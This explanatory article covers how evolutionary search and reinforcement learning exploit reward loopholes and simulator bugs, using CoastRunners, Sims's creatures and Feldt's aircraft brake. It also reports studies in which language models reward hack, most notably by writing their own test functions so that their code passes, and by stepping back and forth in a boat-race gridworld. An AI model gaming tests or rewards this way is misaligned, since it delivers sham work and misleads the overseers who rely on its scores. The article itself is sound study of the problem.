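# How evolutionary search and deep reinforcement learning found exploits in games and simulators

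## How evolutionary search and reinforcement learning come upon an exploit

Evolutionary algorithms and reinforcement learning both improve a computer program through trial and error. The program acts and receives a score, and the method then changes the program to make high-scoring behaviour more common. The designer supplies the scoring rule and a place to practise, often a video game or a simulated physical world, and leaves the method to find the behaviour. An exploit is behaviour that earns a high score in a way the designer did not intend.

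In one case, designers wanted a robot arm to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one, and they rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over, which raised its bottom face and earned the reward without any stacking. Nobody had told the program that flipping the block would earn the reward. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues describe the case in *Specification gaming* (2020) and had by then collected around 60 similar examples.

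### Policies, rewards and generations

In reinforcement learning, the program that acts is called an agent, and its policy is the rule that turns what it observes into an action. The policy is usually a neural network, a large formula whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. A typical network might have about a million of them. OpenAI's *Evolution strategies as a scalable alternative to reinforcement learning* (2017) gives the example of the game Pong, in which the network takes in the pixels of the screen and outputs the probability of moving the paddle up, down or not at all.

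A reward is a number that the game or simulator returns after a step, such as a point scored. An episode is one play, from the start to the end or a time limit, and the return is the sum of its rewards. *Part 1* of OpenAI's online introduction to reinforcement learning defines the goal as selecting the policy with the highest expected return.

An evolutionary algorithm runs in rounds called generations. In each generation, it varies a set of candidates, scores them and selects among them. The fitness function computes the score, which plays the same role as reward in reinforcement learning. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of anecdotes from the field, gives the example of a legged robot whose fitness is the distance it walks before it falls.

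### One update of each method

An evolution strategy is an evolutionary algorithm that works directly on lists of numbers, here the parameters of a policy. One update runs as follows.

1. Take the current parameters and make, say, 100 copies, each with a little random noise added.
2. Let each copy play on its own, and add up the reward it collects.
3. Combine the copies into one new set of parameters, giving more weight to those that scored more.

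The steps then repeat. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, write step 3 as θ ← θ + (α/nσ) · Σ Fᵢεᵢ, where θ is the parameters, εᵢ the noise in copy i, Fᵢ the return of that copy, n the number of copies, σ the size of the noise and α the size of the step. The parameters drift towards whatever noise happened to accompany good scores. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, used an even simpler version that takes a weighted average of the best-scoring copies and discards the others.

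A policy-gradient method, the most direct kind of reinforcement learning, keeps a single set of parameters and randomizes the actions. The agent plays a batch of episodes, sampling each action from its policy's probabilities, while the program records every state, action and reward. The update then makes actions that led to high return slightly more likely in the states where the agent took them, and the others slightly less likely. In most versions, "high" means above the policy's own average from that state, and the difference is called the advantage. The agent then plays another batch with the updated policy, and the process repeats.

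OpenAI describes both methods as "guess and check", on parameters for the evolution strategy and on actions for the policy gradient. The difference affects which behaviours a search can reach. On a simulated humanoid, Salimans and colleagues' evolution strategy produced gaits that went sideways or backwards, which they never saw from the policy-gradient method they compared it with. Sampling actions can work better in other cases, such as the first level of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where random actions occasionally reach a key but a network with random parameters is very unlikely to.

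Neither the evolutionary update nor the reinforcement learning update contains a term for what the designer wanted. The evolution strategy evaluates a million policy parameters by one number, the total reward, so it cannot distinguish an episode that used an exploit from one that got the same reward by doing what the designer intended.

### Reward loopholes and implementation bugs

The flipped Lego block is a reward loophole, meaning that the agent exploits what the score counts while the game or simulator works as written. Exploits can also use implementation bugs, which are errors in the code of the game itself, an emulator (a program that imitates a games console) or a physics engine (the part of a simulator that computes motion and contact). In the Atari game Q\*bert, for instance, an agent trained by Chrabaszcz and colleagues triggered a bug that made the platforms blink and the score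 climb rapidly.

Lehman and colleagues sort their anecdotes along nearly the same line, into "misspecified fitness functions" and "unintended debugging". Krakovna and colleagues make less of the distinction, treating a simulator bug as one more false assumption in the designer's description of the task, this time about physics. That diagnosis seems right, but the two kinds of exploit need different fixes. Correcting the code removes an exploit that depends on a bug, but it won't stop a robot arm from flipping a block if the score rewards flipping.

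Some flaws are borderline bugs. For example, a physics engine may use an approximation that works well for ordinary motion but fails for very fast motion, and its author might call this a known limitation rather than an error. Such cases count as bugs here because they produce movement that the modelled physics forbids.

### What it takes to learn an exploit

Evolutionary search and reinforcement learning can learn an exploit only after some trial stumbles on it. Salimans and colleagues write that an evolution strategy improves only if random noise occasionally produces a copy of the policy with a better return. The update weights each copy's noise by its return, so if every copy scores zero, the parameters don't change. A policy gradient stalls for the same reason when no episode in the batch earns any reward.

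The exploit must then score higher than the alternatives, or the update will not move towards it. This was easy for the Lego arm, because an arm that flails about will knock a block over long before it grasps, lifts and places one. If the two blocks are the same height, flipping the red block raises the rewarded face as high as stacking it does, so a policy that already stacked reliably would have gained nothing by flipping.

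The algorithm also affects how much a single discovery of an exploit counts. Salimans and colleagues replace the raw returns with ranks before each update, to keep outliers from dominating. The top-scoring copy then has the same influence whether it beats the runner-up by a million points or by ten. One lucky episode shifts the policy a little, and the other episodes can cancel that shift unless it makes finding the exploit again more likely.

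In a recent experiment outside games, the weight that training gave an exploit depended on how many other attempts succeeded. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, trained small language models to solve programming problems in settings with a deliberate flaw. In one setting, the model could write its own version of the function that tests its answer. Code that compiled received half a point, and code that passed received three more, whether it passed the real tests or only the model's own. The training method compares each attempt with the others at the same problem by subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose the model makes 16 attempts, all of which compile. If an exploit is the only success, its weight is about 3.9. If half the attempts succeed, its weight is 1, and if all succeed, it is 0.

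### How many episodes a rare exploit needs

Suppose that each episode hits the exploit with probability p, independently of the others. An episode misses with probability 1 − p, and N episodes all miss with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one hit is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If each episode independently has probability p of hitting the exploit, the chance of no hits in N episodes is (1 − p)^N. When p is small, this falls to 0.05 at N ≈ ln(20)/p, so about 3/p episodes give a 95% chance of at least one hit.

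If one episode in a million hits an exploit by accident, a run of 100,000 episodes has about a 10% chance of finding it, a run of a million has a 63% chance, and a run of about 3 million has a 95% chance. A person at the controls would almost never hit such an exploit by accident, but a run of 300 million episodes should hit it about 300 times.

The wait also varies widely between runs. With the same p of one in a million, a quarter of runs would have their first hit before episode 290,000, and another quarter would still not have had one by episode 1.38 million. Two runs with identical setups can easily differ fivefold in when they find the same flaw, by chance alone. This matters for the famous cases, since some of them rest on very few runs.

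### Why p does not stay put

The formula assumes that the probability of finding the exploit is the same in every episode, but training is meant to change what the agent tries. If pₜ is the probability in episode t, the chance of finding the exploit at least once is close to 1 − e^(−S), where S is the sum of all the pₜ so far. A 95% chance therefore requires S to reach about 3.

Learning can increase that sum quickly. Suppose a bug sits in a part of a game that a beginner almost never reaches, so that p starts at one in a billion. As the agent learns the ordinary skills the designer wanted, it starts to reach that part in most episodes, and p climbs to one in a thousand. From then on, 3,000 episodes are enough to make hitting the bug likely.

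Training can also make an exploit less likely to be found. OpenAI's *Vanilla Policy Gradient*, a documentation page for the simplest method of this family, warns that the policy typically becomes "progressively less random" during training, because the update favours rewards already found, and that it may get stuck. Suppose p, the chance of hitting the exploit in one episode, begins at one in a million and halves after every 100,000 episodes. The sum of p over all episodes then never passes 0.2, and the chance of ever hitting the exploit stays below about 18%, however long the run. Training can miss intended solutions in a similar way. In the submarine game Seaquest, most of the evolution-strategy runs of Chrabaszcz and colleagues settled on diving to the sea floor and shooting left and right until the oxygen ran out. This is poor play, but it scores far better than random play, and the three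 researchers believe that made it hard to leave.

Deng and colleagues have the best measurements of how exploits spread during training, taken from 325 runs, though again with code rather than games. They recorded the first training step at which at least half of all attempts used the exploit. More attempts per problem could make that step come earlier, as the formula would suggest for an exploit that is rare at the start. But the starting rate did not fully determine the timing. Some models that used the exploit more often before training took longer to reach the halfway mark, and repeated runs with identical settings gave different results. Putting easy problems first also tended to make the exploit spread sooner. Deng and colleagues tentatively suggest that this is because the hard problems are then concentrated at the end, where correct answers are scarce and compete only weakly with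 the exploit.

These results cover two flaws and two model sizes, and they measure takeover, which happens after the first hit, so they test discovery and competition together. Still, they suggest that the constant-p formula predicts fairly well whether a run will ever find a flaw, but poorly when the flaw will take over. The kind of flaw also affects timing. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), where language models train on rubric scores, exploits of tone and word choice tended to appear early and self-praise later.

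### Three factors and what each should predict

Search volume is the number of episodes or candidate evaluations in a training run. If it mainly determines which flaws are found, common exploits should appear early and rare ones late, and long runs should find exploits that short runs miss. A run of N episodes should almost always find an exploit whose probability per episode, p, is well above 3/N, and seldom find one whose p is well below 1/N. An intricate exploit that appears within the first few generations would be evidence against this. So would a difference between two algorithms given the same number of episodes, which there is reason to expect, since Krakovna and colleagues argue that a very good algorithm may find an intricate solution that a poorer one would miss. Episode counts are also hard to compare across methods. Salimans and colleagues needed 3 to 10 times as much data as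 a leading reinforcement-learning method to match it on most Atari games.

Reward density is how often an agent receives reward as it acts. Designers often raise it by rewarding partial progress, a practice known as reward shaping. Dense reward should make exploits appear early and close to the rewarded steps, typically as a small reward that the agent can collect repeatedly. It may also keep the agent there and so prevent it from finding a bigger exploit further away. When reward is sparse, an agent should be unlikely to stumble on an exploit that lies many exact actions from the last reward, because the odds of performing a fixed sequence by chance fall exponentially with its length. Something other than reward would have to lead the agent there.

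Salimans and colleagues list indifference to whether rewards are sparse or dense among the advantages of evolution strategies. The method is indifferent in the sense that it uses only the total reward for an episode, so the timing of the points within the episode does not matter. This does not help when no member of the population scores, which is the problem with the key in Montezuma's Revenge.

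Simulator fidelity is how closely a simulator behaves like the system it models, especially in unusual states, because a search isn't limited to the states the programmer had in mind. Lehman and colleagues observe that physics simulators rarely match the real world exactly, and that evolution sometimes amplifies the small flaws that remain. Lower fidelity should therefore lead to more exploits of implementation bugs, and more common ones, with a larger p. Better physics should remove those exploits but not reward loopholes, since the Lego arm could flip a real block just as well. Old video games are different because they don't model another system, so a perfect emulator will reproduce every bug that the original programmers left in.

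The simulators with the crudest physics are often also the ones in which the most search is done, so it is hard to tell afterward whether an exploit was found because of the physics or the amount of search. Researchers use simulators because they often run much faster than real time, which allows more generations, and a coarse simulator takes little compute to run.

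## The CoastRunners boat that circled for points

One of the best-known exploits did not involve faulty physics. In 2016 OpenAI trained a reinforcement-learning agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which most people try to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes how the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and keep knocking over three targets, timing its passes to arrive just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track. It still scored 20 percent higher than human players on average, which Clark and Amodei say was more than it could have scored by completing the course normally.

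OpenAI had included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games because its researchers assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. Clark and Amodei mention no bug. The targets awarded the points that the game's programmers had assigned to them, so the circling counts as a reward loophole.

Clark and Amodei don't report the algorithm settings, the number of runs or episodes, or when in training the circling began. We therefore don't know how much search it took to find the exploit, or whether a shorter run would have missed the lagoon.

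### Why the loop is easy to reach

The agent could find the three well-timed hits on its circular route one at a time, because the game awards points as soon as the boat hits each target.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an untrained boat drifting around the lagoon hits each of the three targets on one pass in ten, independently of the others. If the game gave points only for hitting all three in one circle, one circle in 1,000 would score. Since each target gives points separately, about 27% of circles score (1 − 0.9³). Training then makes the steering that led to a hit more common. A boat that hits one target, wanders, and hits it again after it reappears is already scoring with a poor version of the loop. Adding a second target or improving the timing raises the score further. The agent never has to give up points to get closer to the finished exploit.

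Besides dense reward, the lagoon probably had the advantage of giving the boat more practice. The boat returns to the same few positions every few seconds, so it can immediately practice whatever it learns there, whereas it reaches a bend late in the course at most once per race. Dense reward alone does not explain why circling won, since the course has targets too.

OpenAI left out episode counts for CoastRunners, but *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) reports them for a small "boat race" modelled on the game. The boat moves one square at a time around a square track with four arrow tiles. Entering an arrow tile in the clockwise direction earns 3 points, every step loses 1, and an episode lasts 100 steps. A hidden score, which the agent never received, measured net clockwise progress. The researchers trained two standard deep reinforcement-learning algorithms, A2C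 and Rainbow, for a million steps per run, or about 10,000 episodes. Both learned to step back and forth over an arrow tile instead of driving laps.

A third algorithm, PPO, behaves the same way. In *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026), agents that PPO trained on the visible reward alone found the exploit unaided, so the researchers had to train on the hidden score to get agents that didn't use it. Ten thousand episodes is a small search for this field, but a track of eight squares is also far smaller than a racing game, so the figure shows only that agents can find a loop of this kind with little search.

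### When circling is the best possible play

Circling may have been the best way for the agent to score points or only a good one, depending on how many points the loop gave compared with the course. The numbers in the following example are invented.

A boat sits at the mouth of the lagoon, and each target is worth 100 points. One circle takes 10 seconds and hits three targets, earning 30 points a second. The rest of the course takes 60 seconds and has 24 evenly spaced targets, earning 40 points a second, but the race ends at the finish line. The boat therefore scores faster on the course but can keep scoring for longer by circling in the lagoon.

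With a time limit, the boat's total is the points it scores. If there is no limit, researchers usually apply a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which multiplies a reward t seconds away by γᵗ. Circling forever is then worth 30/(1 − γ), and finishing is worth 40(1 − γ⁶⁰)/(1 − γ).

| Policy | 60-second limit | 180-second limit | No limit, γ = 0.95 | No limit, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finish at once | 2,400 | 2,400 | 763 | 1,811 |
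| Circle throughout | 1,800 | 5,400 | 600 | 3,000 |
| Circle, then finish in the last 60 seconds | 2,400 | 6,000 | n/a | n/a |

Circling scores more than heading straight for the finish if the time limit is longer than 80 seconds. In the three-minute race, however, the best of the three policies is to circle for two minutes and then head for the finish. Circling until time runs out is optimal only if finishing the course earns fewer points per second than circling in the lagoon, which here means that the rest of the course has fewer than 18 targets.

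With discounting, circling for a while and then finishing is worth a weighted average of circling forever and finishing right away, so it can't beat the better of the two. Circling forever is better when the discount factor γ is above roughly 0.977, the point where γ⁶⁰ exceeds 1/4. Below that, the denser targets on the course are worth more than the endless supply in the lagoon. If the course's 2,400 points arrived only at the finish line, circling would win at every discount factor.

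OpenAI claims that circling scored higher than completing the course in the normal way. It did not compare circling with a strategy of circling first and finishing late. Krakovna and colleagues go further and write that the points "changed the optimal policy" to going in circles. That may well be true, but showing it would require the game's actual target values and timings.

In the gridworld, a lap takes eight steps and crosses four arrow tiles, for 4 × 3 − 8 = 4 points. Eight steps back and forth over one arrow tile earn the same total. The visible reward therefore gives an agent no reason to prefer laps, and the back-and-forth move is much easier to find. The incentive was worse in CoastRunners, where the loop scored more points than the race.

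Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, explain more generally when rewarding an intermediate step goes wrong. Their example has three states: a waiting state with reward 0, a stepping stone with reward −1, and a goal with a large reward M. After each visit to the goal, the agent returns to the waiting state for a long time. Suppose the designer gives a reward of M/20 for the stepping stone to help the agent learn. If the wait averages 100 steps, a full trip earns 1.05M in about 102 steps, or roughly M/97 a step. Staying on the stepping stone earns M/20 a step, almost five times as much, but is the worst available policy by the true reward. The problem arises when the goal is hard to revisit and the stepping stone is easy to revisit, as in CoastRunners, where the race has one finish but the lagoon's targets reappeared in the time the boat took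 to circle once.

### Bonuses that sum to zero around a loop

Designers can reward partial progress without creating such loops. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed how in 1999. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, such as the share of the course already behind the boat. A move from s to s′ then earns the bonus

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

on top of the original reward. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that a bonus of this form leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, and that no other form guarantees this in every environment.

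The reason is easiest to see without discounting (γ = 1). Suppose a boat goes from A to B to C and back to A, where the potentials are 500, 600 and 700. Its bonuses are Φ(B) − Φ(A) = 100, Φ(C) − Φ(B) = 100 and Φ(A) − Φ(C) = −200. They sum to zero, as they would for any potentials, because each potential is added once and subtracted once. With discounting, the bonuses over n steps add up to γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the first state and sₙ the last. As n grows, the first term vanishes and every policy from the same start receives the same total, −Φ(s₀), so the bonus can't alter which policy is best.

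The CoastRunners targets fail this test for any choice of potential. A potential-based bonus would sum to zero over a full circle, because the boat is back where it started and the targets are back in place, but the boat's score rises by the points from three targets.

Krakovna and colleagues describe the target points as a shaping reward and the case as an example of poor shaping. In OpenAI's account, however, the points were the game's score, and Clark and Amodei mention no separate reward for finishing. This difference affects the remedy. The 1999 result protects the optimum of an original reward, so OpenAI would first have had to write one for CoastRunners. A bonus for progress would then have made that reward easier to learn from. Rewarding only finishing would also have removed the incentive to circle, but it would have left an untrained boat with almost nothing to learn from, the same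 difficulty as in Montezuma's Revenge.

Leike and colleagues likewise trace the gridworld exploit to a reward that is not potential-based. That explanation is correct but incomplete, because the intended behaviour in the gridworld is also a loop. An undiscounted potential-based bonus, with a potential that depends only on the boat's position, would sum to zero over a full lap as well as over the exploit. To favour laps, the designer would have to count them in the original reward, before adding any bonus.

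### How experts write dense rewards

OpenAI took its dense reward from a game, but researchers usually write their own. For *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues watched 30 people write one. Eighteen were doctoral students or postdocs, and the rest were master's students and advanced undergraduates with a background in reinforcement learning. Each had an hour to train an agent in a small gridworld called Hungry Thirsty, with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, and thirst returns with a 10% chance at each step. The agent's true score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it is not hungry.

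Each participant's reward function consisted of just four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not, but 53% of the participants submitted a reward whose optimal policy was wrong in at least one layout of food and water. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of the rewards were valid, compared with 47% when they were in opposite corners.

One participant's reward created almost exactly the same problem as the lagoon in CoastRunners. It gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being thirsty but not hungry, and −1 for being both. The optimal policy under this reward is to drink forever, even though its ranking of the four situations looks sensible. An agent standing at the water can collect 0.3 at every step, while a walk to the food risks a thirsty trip back at −1 a step.

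Booth and colleagues trace most such errors to this habit of ranking states. In the sessions, 83% of the experts reasoned about how good each state was, and only 30% mentioned how reward adds up over time, which is the quantity the algorithm maximizes. Nearly all (97%) added rewards for partial progress, although every available algorithm could learn the task from the plain measure of success.

Trial and error also led participants to fit their rewards to the algorithm they were testing with. Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid at least in the easy layouts, 15 had earlier tried a reward that did significantly better than the one they submitted with at least one of three standard algorithms. In separate computer experiments, Booth and colleagues scored 5,196 reward functions under different discount factors. The rankings at γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8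 were almost unrelated (rank correlation 0.07). A designer who tests a dense reward at one discount factor therefore learns little about how it will behave at another.

The study covers one toy task in one-hour sessions, and researchers with more time might catch more of their mistakes. But the task had only four numbers to set, and there are far more ways to make a mistake in a racing game.

### The proposed remedies and the tests of them

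OpenAI suggested three ways to avoid such failures, apart from writing rewards more carefully. The agent could learn from human demonstrations, since nearly all people would try to complete the course. People could judge its episodes, and Clark and Amodei thought a very small amount of this feedback might have stopped the circling. Or the agent could train on many similar games and infer a "common sense" reward that prioritizes finishing the race. They warned that the last idea could backfire, for example if an agent learned a mild penalty for leaving the road and applied it in a game with higher stakes.

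Nobody appears to have published a test of any of these on CoastRunners. Leike and colleagues discuss demonstrations and human feedback as possible solutions to the problems in their gridworlds but test neither.

The closest evidence on the first two remedies comes from other video games. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), agents learned a reward from people's choices between short clips of play, together with demonstrations. Combining the two worked better than using either alone. Persistent exploits appeared only when the researchers froze the feedback, so people who kept watching could correct them. But the human judge also favoured clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction, and the learned reward then kept the agent repeating fruitless behaviour. OpenAI's suggestion could be read as a small amount of feedback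 given once, which looks weaker than continued feedback.

In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, Gallego (2026) had a language model plan the boat's moves in the boat race, receive a one-bit warning for each counter-clockwise step, and rewrite its own instructions after every few episodes. With warnings, Claude Sonnet 4.6 drove clockwise and typically triggered none, but it did the same with no feedback, so the result does not show that warnings cure an exploit. When the model revised its instructions using only the visible reward, it usually got worse, which Gallego calls reward hacking. But its median visible reward fell from 10 to −5, so it was not exploiting the score in the sense used here.

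Language models also allow a rough check of the third remedy, because they already know about many games. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave several models the boat race in text form without stating its purpose. Qwen3-235B-Thinking drove laps and averaged 48.4 on the hidden score, out of a possible 50 in 50 steps. GPT-5-mini ended up stepping back and forth between two squares. Qwen3-235B-Instruct's hidden score rose from −9 to 22 when it was prompted to complete laps. Without that hint, its visible reward was about −20, so the hint mostly helped a model that was failing on both scores.

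Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the visible reward, and all of them converged on the back-and-forth move. The two largest reached a visible reward of about 22, close to the 25 that either laps or moving back and forth can earn in 50 steps, but their hidden score was near zero. A modest bonus for random behaviour changed nothing, and a bonus ten times larger made training collapse. These models had scored near the minimum before training, so the reward did not override an existing ability to do the task.

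## Evolved creatures and machines that exploited physics simulators

The CoastRunners boat scored its points in a game that worked as programmed, but many older exploits depended on errors in simulated physics. Researchers found these exploits in experiments that evolved virtual animals, robots and control programs, and for years shared them mostly by word of mouth.

The anthology by Lehman and colleagues is the main written source for the cases in this section. Its organizers sent a call for anecdotes to mailing lists on digital evolution, received 90 submissions and chose 32, which represent the work of more than 50 researchers. The people behind each chosen story became co-authors, including Karl Sims, Peter Krčah, Nick Cheney and Robert Feldt, whose experiments appear below. The accounts are therefore first-hand, but they are recollections, some of them more than 20 years old. Because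 the organizers picked the most striking stories, the anthology can't show how common exploits are. It also gives no population sizes or generation counts for these cases, though other records supply some of these details for Sims's and Feldt's experiments.

### Sims's swimmers and the Euler method

In the early 1990s, Sims evolved creatures that swam, walked and jumped in a simulated world. Their bodies were rigid blocks connected by joints, and a small network of computing elements turned sensor signals into forces at the joints. Evolution varied the body and the network together. *Evolved Virtual Creatures* (Sims, 1994), the notes to a video of the results, describes many independent runs with populations of several hundred creatures. The notes also mention a reel of "bloopers", in which creatures scored in ways Sims had not expected.

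For the creatures he published, Sims typically used a population of 300, kept the best fifth of each generation and ran 50 to 100 generations, so one run tested at most about 30,000 creatures. A run of 100 generations took around three hours on a parallel computer with 32 processors. The runs that went wrong may have differed in length.

To evolve swimming creatures, Sims turned off gravity, added drag and rewarded speed. Some creatures reached unrealistic speeds by rapidly twitching small body parts. Lehman and colleagues attribute this to the Euler method, which the simulator first used to compute motion.

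A simulator advances in small time steps. The Euler method takes the velocity and the force at the start of a step and treats both as constant until the step ends. For a block on a spring, with position x, velocity v and frequency ω in radians per second, one step of length h is

x′ = x + hv

v′ = v − hω²x

Suppose ω = 1, h = 0.1, and the block starts at x = 1 with v = 0. Its energy per unit of mass is ½(v² + ω²x²) = 0.5, and without friction it should stay at 0.5. After one step the block is still at x = 1, because its velocity was zero when the step began, but v is now −0.1 and the energy is 0.505. After two steps x = 0.99, v = −0.2 and the energy is 0.51005.

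Putting the two update rules into the energy formula gives the general result. The terms in xv cancel, which leaves

E′ = (1 + (ωh)²) E.

With ωh = 0.1, the block's energy grows by 1% at every step, so after 100 steps it has 1.01¹⁰⁰ ≈ 2.7 times its initial energy, although nothing has pushed it.

A trial of T seconds contains T/h steps, so the energy grows by a factor of roughly e^(ω²hT). Doubling the frequency of the motion quadruples the exponent. The table shows the growth factor for a trial of ten simulated seconds, the length Sims used on land, with invented frequencies and step lengths.

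| Motion | h = 0.01 s | h = 0.005 s | h = 0.001 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| ω = 1 (one cycle in 6.3 s) | 1.11 | 1.05 | 1.01 |
| ω = 3 (one cycle in 2.1 s) | 2.5 | 1.6 | 1.09 |
| ω = 10 (one cycle in 0.63 s) | 21,000 | 147 | 2.7 |

Drag can hide the error completely when the motion is slow. If the water exerts a drag force of c times the velocity per unit of mass, each step multiplies the energy by an average of 1 − ch + (ωh)², so energy builds up only when ω²h is larger than c. With h = 0.01 and c = 0.25, the gain and loss balance at ω = 5, or one cycle in about 1.3 seconds. Slower cycles lose energy, as they should, so a programmer watching ordinary paddling would see nothing wrong. This fits the anthology's remark that the Euler method worked well for typical motion.

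Muscle forces drove Sims's creatures, but his published design also put a spring force at the limit of each joint to push back any part that bent too far. These springs may explain why the twitching parts were small. A part half as long with the same proportions has 1/32 of the resistance to turning, so an equally stiff spring makes it oscillate almost six times as fast. The exponent in the energy gain is then 32 times as large.

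This exploit could probably evolve gradually. A mutation that made a flap slightly smaller or a twitch slightly faster would increase the creature's speed, and so its fitness, well before it reached the extreme form that Sims noticed.

Sims's published simulator used a fourth-order Runge–Kutta method, which evaluates the forces several times per step, and it adjusted the step length to limit the estimated error. In the textbook version, a block with ωh = 0.1 loses about one part in 72 million of its energy per step, compared with the 1% it gains under Euler's method. After Sims patched this and other exploits, creatures evolved many ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics.

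Sims concluded that evolving creatures would inevitably find any bug that leaks energy, even a rounding error. This claim seems too strong for rare bugs. A run of 30,000 tests will usually miss a flaw that only one creature in a million triggers by chance, unless selection leads the population towards it. A run without exploits is therefore weak evidence that the simulator is free of bugs.

### Jumpers that collided with themselves

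Sims's jumpers used a bug in the collision code. When a creature brought the corners of two of its own body parts together in a certain way, the bug threw it into the air. In real physics, the forces between two parts of one body are equal and opposite, so a creature can't lift itself by hitting itself and has to push against the ground.

Collisions are a common weak point in simulators because they happen abruptly. Two solid blocks that are apart at the end of one time step may overlap at the end of the next, which real blocks can't do. The program then has to apply an artificial force to separate them, and at a corner even the direction of that force can be ambiguous. Lehman and colleagues don't identify the exact error, but they report that Sims patched it, and they mention no later exploit by his jumpers. His published simulator shortened a time step whenever parts would overlap by more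 than a set amount.

This exploit seems harder to evolve gradually than the twitching, because a creature whose corners almost touch in the right way gets no lift from the bug. Some creature probably had to trigger it by accident while moving about. A single launch would then have been enough to rank that creature first in the population.

### Soft robots that shed cells

Cheney and his collaborators evolved the bodies of soft robots made of many small cells. To save computing time, their simulator estimated how short the time steps had to be for each robot. It treated robots with more cells as less stable and gave them shorter steps, so robots with few cells got long ones.

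Lehman and colleagues describe robots that evolved to have only a few cells, which gave them a long simulation time step. Their lowest cells could sink into the ground within one step, before the program detected any contact. At the next step, the physics engine applied an upward force to push those cells out. As this repeated, the robots vibrated and drifted quickly across the ground.

A simple model shows why the length of the time step matters so much. Suppose a cell just above the ground moves down at 1 metre per second. It can sink at most 1 millimetre before the engine reacts if the step is 1 millisecond, and 10 millimetres if the step is 10 milliseconds. If the engine pushes back like a spring, the energy it adds grows with the square of the depth, so the longer step can add 100 times as much. A real cell would need that much energy to press into the ground, but the simulated cell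 needs none because the ground exerts no force on it as it sinks.

Sims's simulator applied the Euler method to every creature in the same way, but here each robot's body determined how accurately the program simulated it. Selection for speed therefore also favored bodies that the program simulated badly. Mutation could easily remove cells, and a robot could benefit before reaching the minimum size, as long as each reduction lengthened the time step.

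To prevent the exploit, the researchers increased the damping on contact with the ground, raised the minimum robot size and changed how the time step was calculated so that cells sank less into the ground. The anthology reports more realistic results afterwards and no new exploit.

### Feldt's aircraft brake

Feldt's experiment shows that finding an exploit can take very little search. In 1997 he used genetic programming, a form of evolution in which the candidates are computer programs, to design a controller for stopping aircraft on a runway. An incoming plane hooks onto a cable, and the controller sets the brake pressure on the two drums from which the cable unwinds. According to Feldt (1998), *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming*, the plane had to stop within 335 metres without subjecting the pilot to more than 2.8 g of deceleration, the cable to more than 360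 kilonewtons of force, or the hook to more force than the aircraft's structure could bear. Programs received penalty points for each violation, so a perfect score was zero.

Feldt expected the task to take many generations. According to Lehman and colleagues, nearly perfect solutions appeared almost immediately, even for heavy bombers. Feldt found no bug in the evolutionary algorithm and began to suspect the simulator. According to the anthology, the programs were creating forces so large that the calculation overflowed and the stored number rolled over to zero. The simulator then recorded no stress on the plane, the cable or the pilot.

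No real brake could do this. The heaviest task in the specification was stopping a plane with 88.1 million joules of kinetic energy. Doing so within 335 metres takes an average force of at least 263 kilonewtons.

Feldt's earlier account, *An Interactive Software Development Workbench based on Biomimetic Algorithms* (2002), describes the error differently. At a particular point in the simulation, the programs returned "not a number" (NaN), a special value that computers use for undefined results such as zero divided by zero. The simulator didn't handle the value correctly, and the plane stopped without the brake expending any energy.

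The 2002 version is more specific, closer to the event, and more consistent with how computers calculate. In standard floating-point arithmetic, which the controllers used, a number that is too large becomes infinity rather than rolling over, as is typical in whole-number arithmetic. NaN would explain the perfect scores, because checking whether NaN is greater than a limit always returns false, so a rule such as "add a penalty if the force exceeds 360 kilonewtons" would add no penalty. Both accounts could be true if huge forces became infinite and a later operation, such as infinity minus infinity, produced NaN, but neither describes that sequence.

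Neither gives the generation in which the exploit appeared. Feldt's published experiment used 1,000 programs and 200 generations, so each run made up to 200,000 program evaluations, each on 25 simulated landings. He completed 80 runs in five days. The best of the 80 resulting programs still failed 392 of 10,000 test landings, and the average program failed about 1,299. These were presumably the runs after the repair, since Feldt reports that he fixed the fault, reviewed the simulator for similar ones and restarted the experiment. The flawed simulator, by contrast, had yielded near-perfect scores almost at once.

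*Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases* (Feldt, 1999) reports that all the programs in the population soon used the exploit, and the experiment's settings make that speed plausible. The initial programs were random formulas that could always use division, so undefined results may well have been common. If one random program in 1,000 returned NaN ("not a number") at the right moment, a first generation of 1,000 programs had a 63% chance of containing at least one. Feldt then chose parents by tournament, drawing five programs at random and letting the best reproduce. A program with a perfect score wins almost every tournament it enters, so at first its copies increase about fivefold each generation. Without mutation or recombination to disrupt it, one such program would fill the population in five or six generations.

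That takeover also made the fault easy to diagnose, because Feldt could trace the simulation of any one program and see what was wrong. The restarted experiment produced no perfect scores that would suggest another fault of the same kind. When Feldt later examined 400 programs from an extended version of the experiment, he found a real engineering trade-off, with some programs braking harder to stop sooner and others braking more gently and stopping later.

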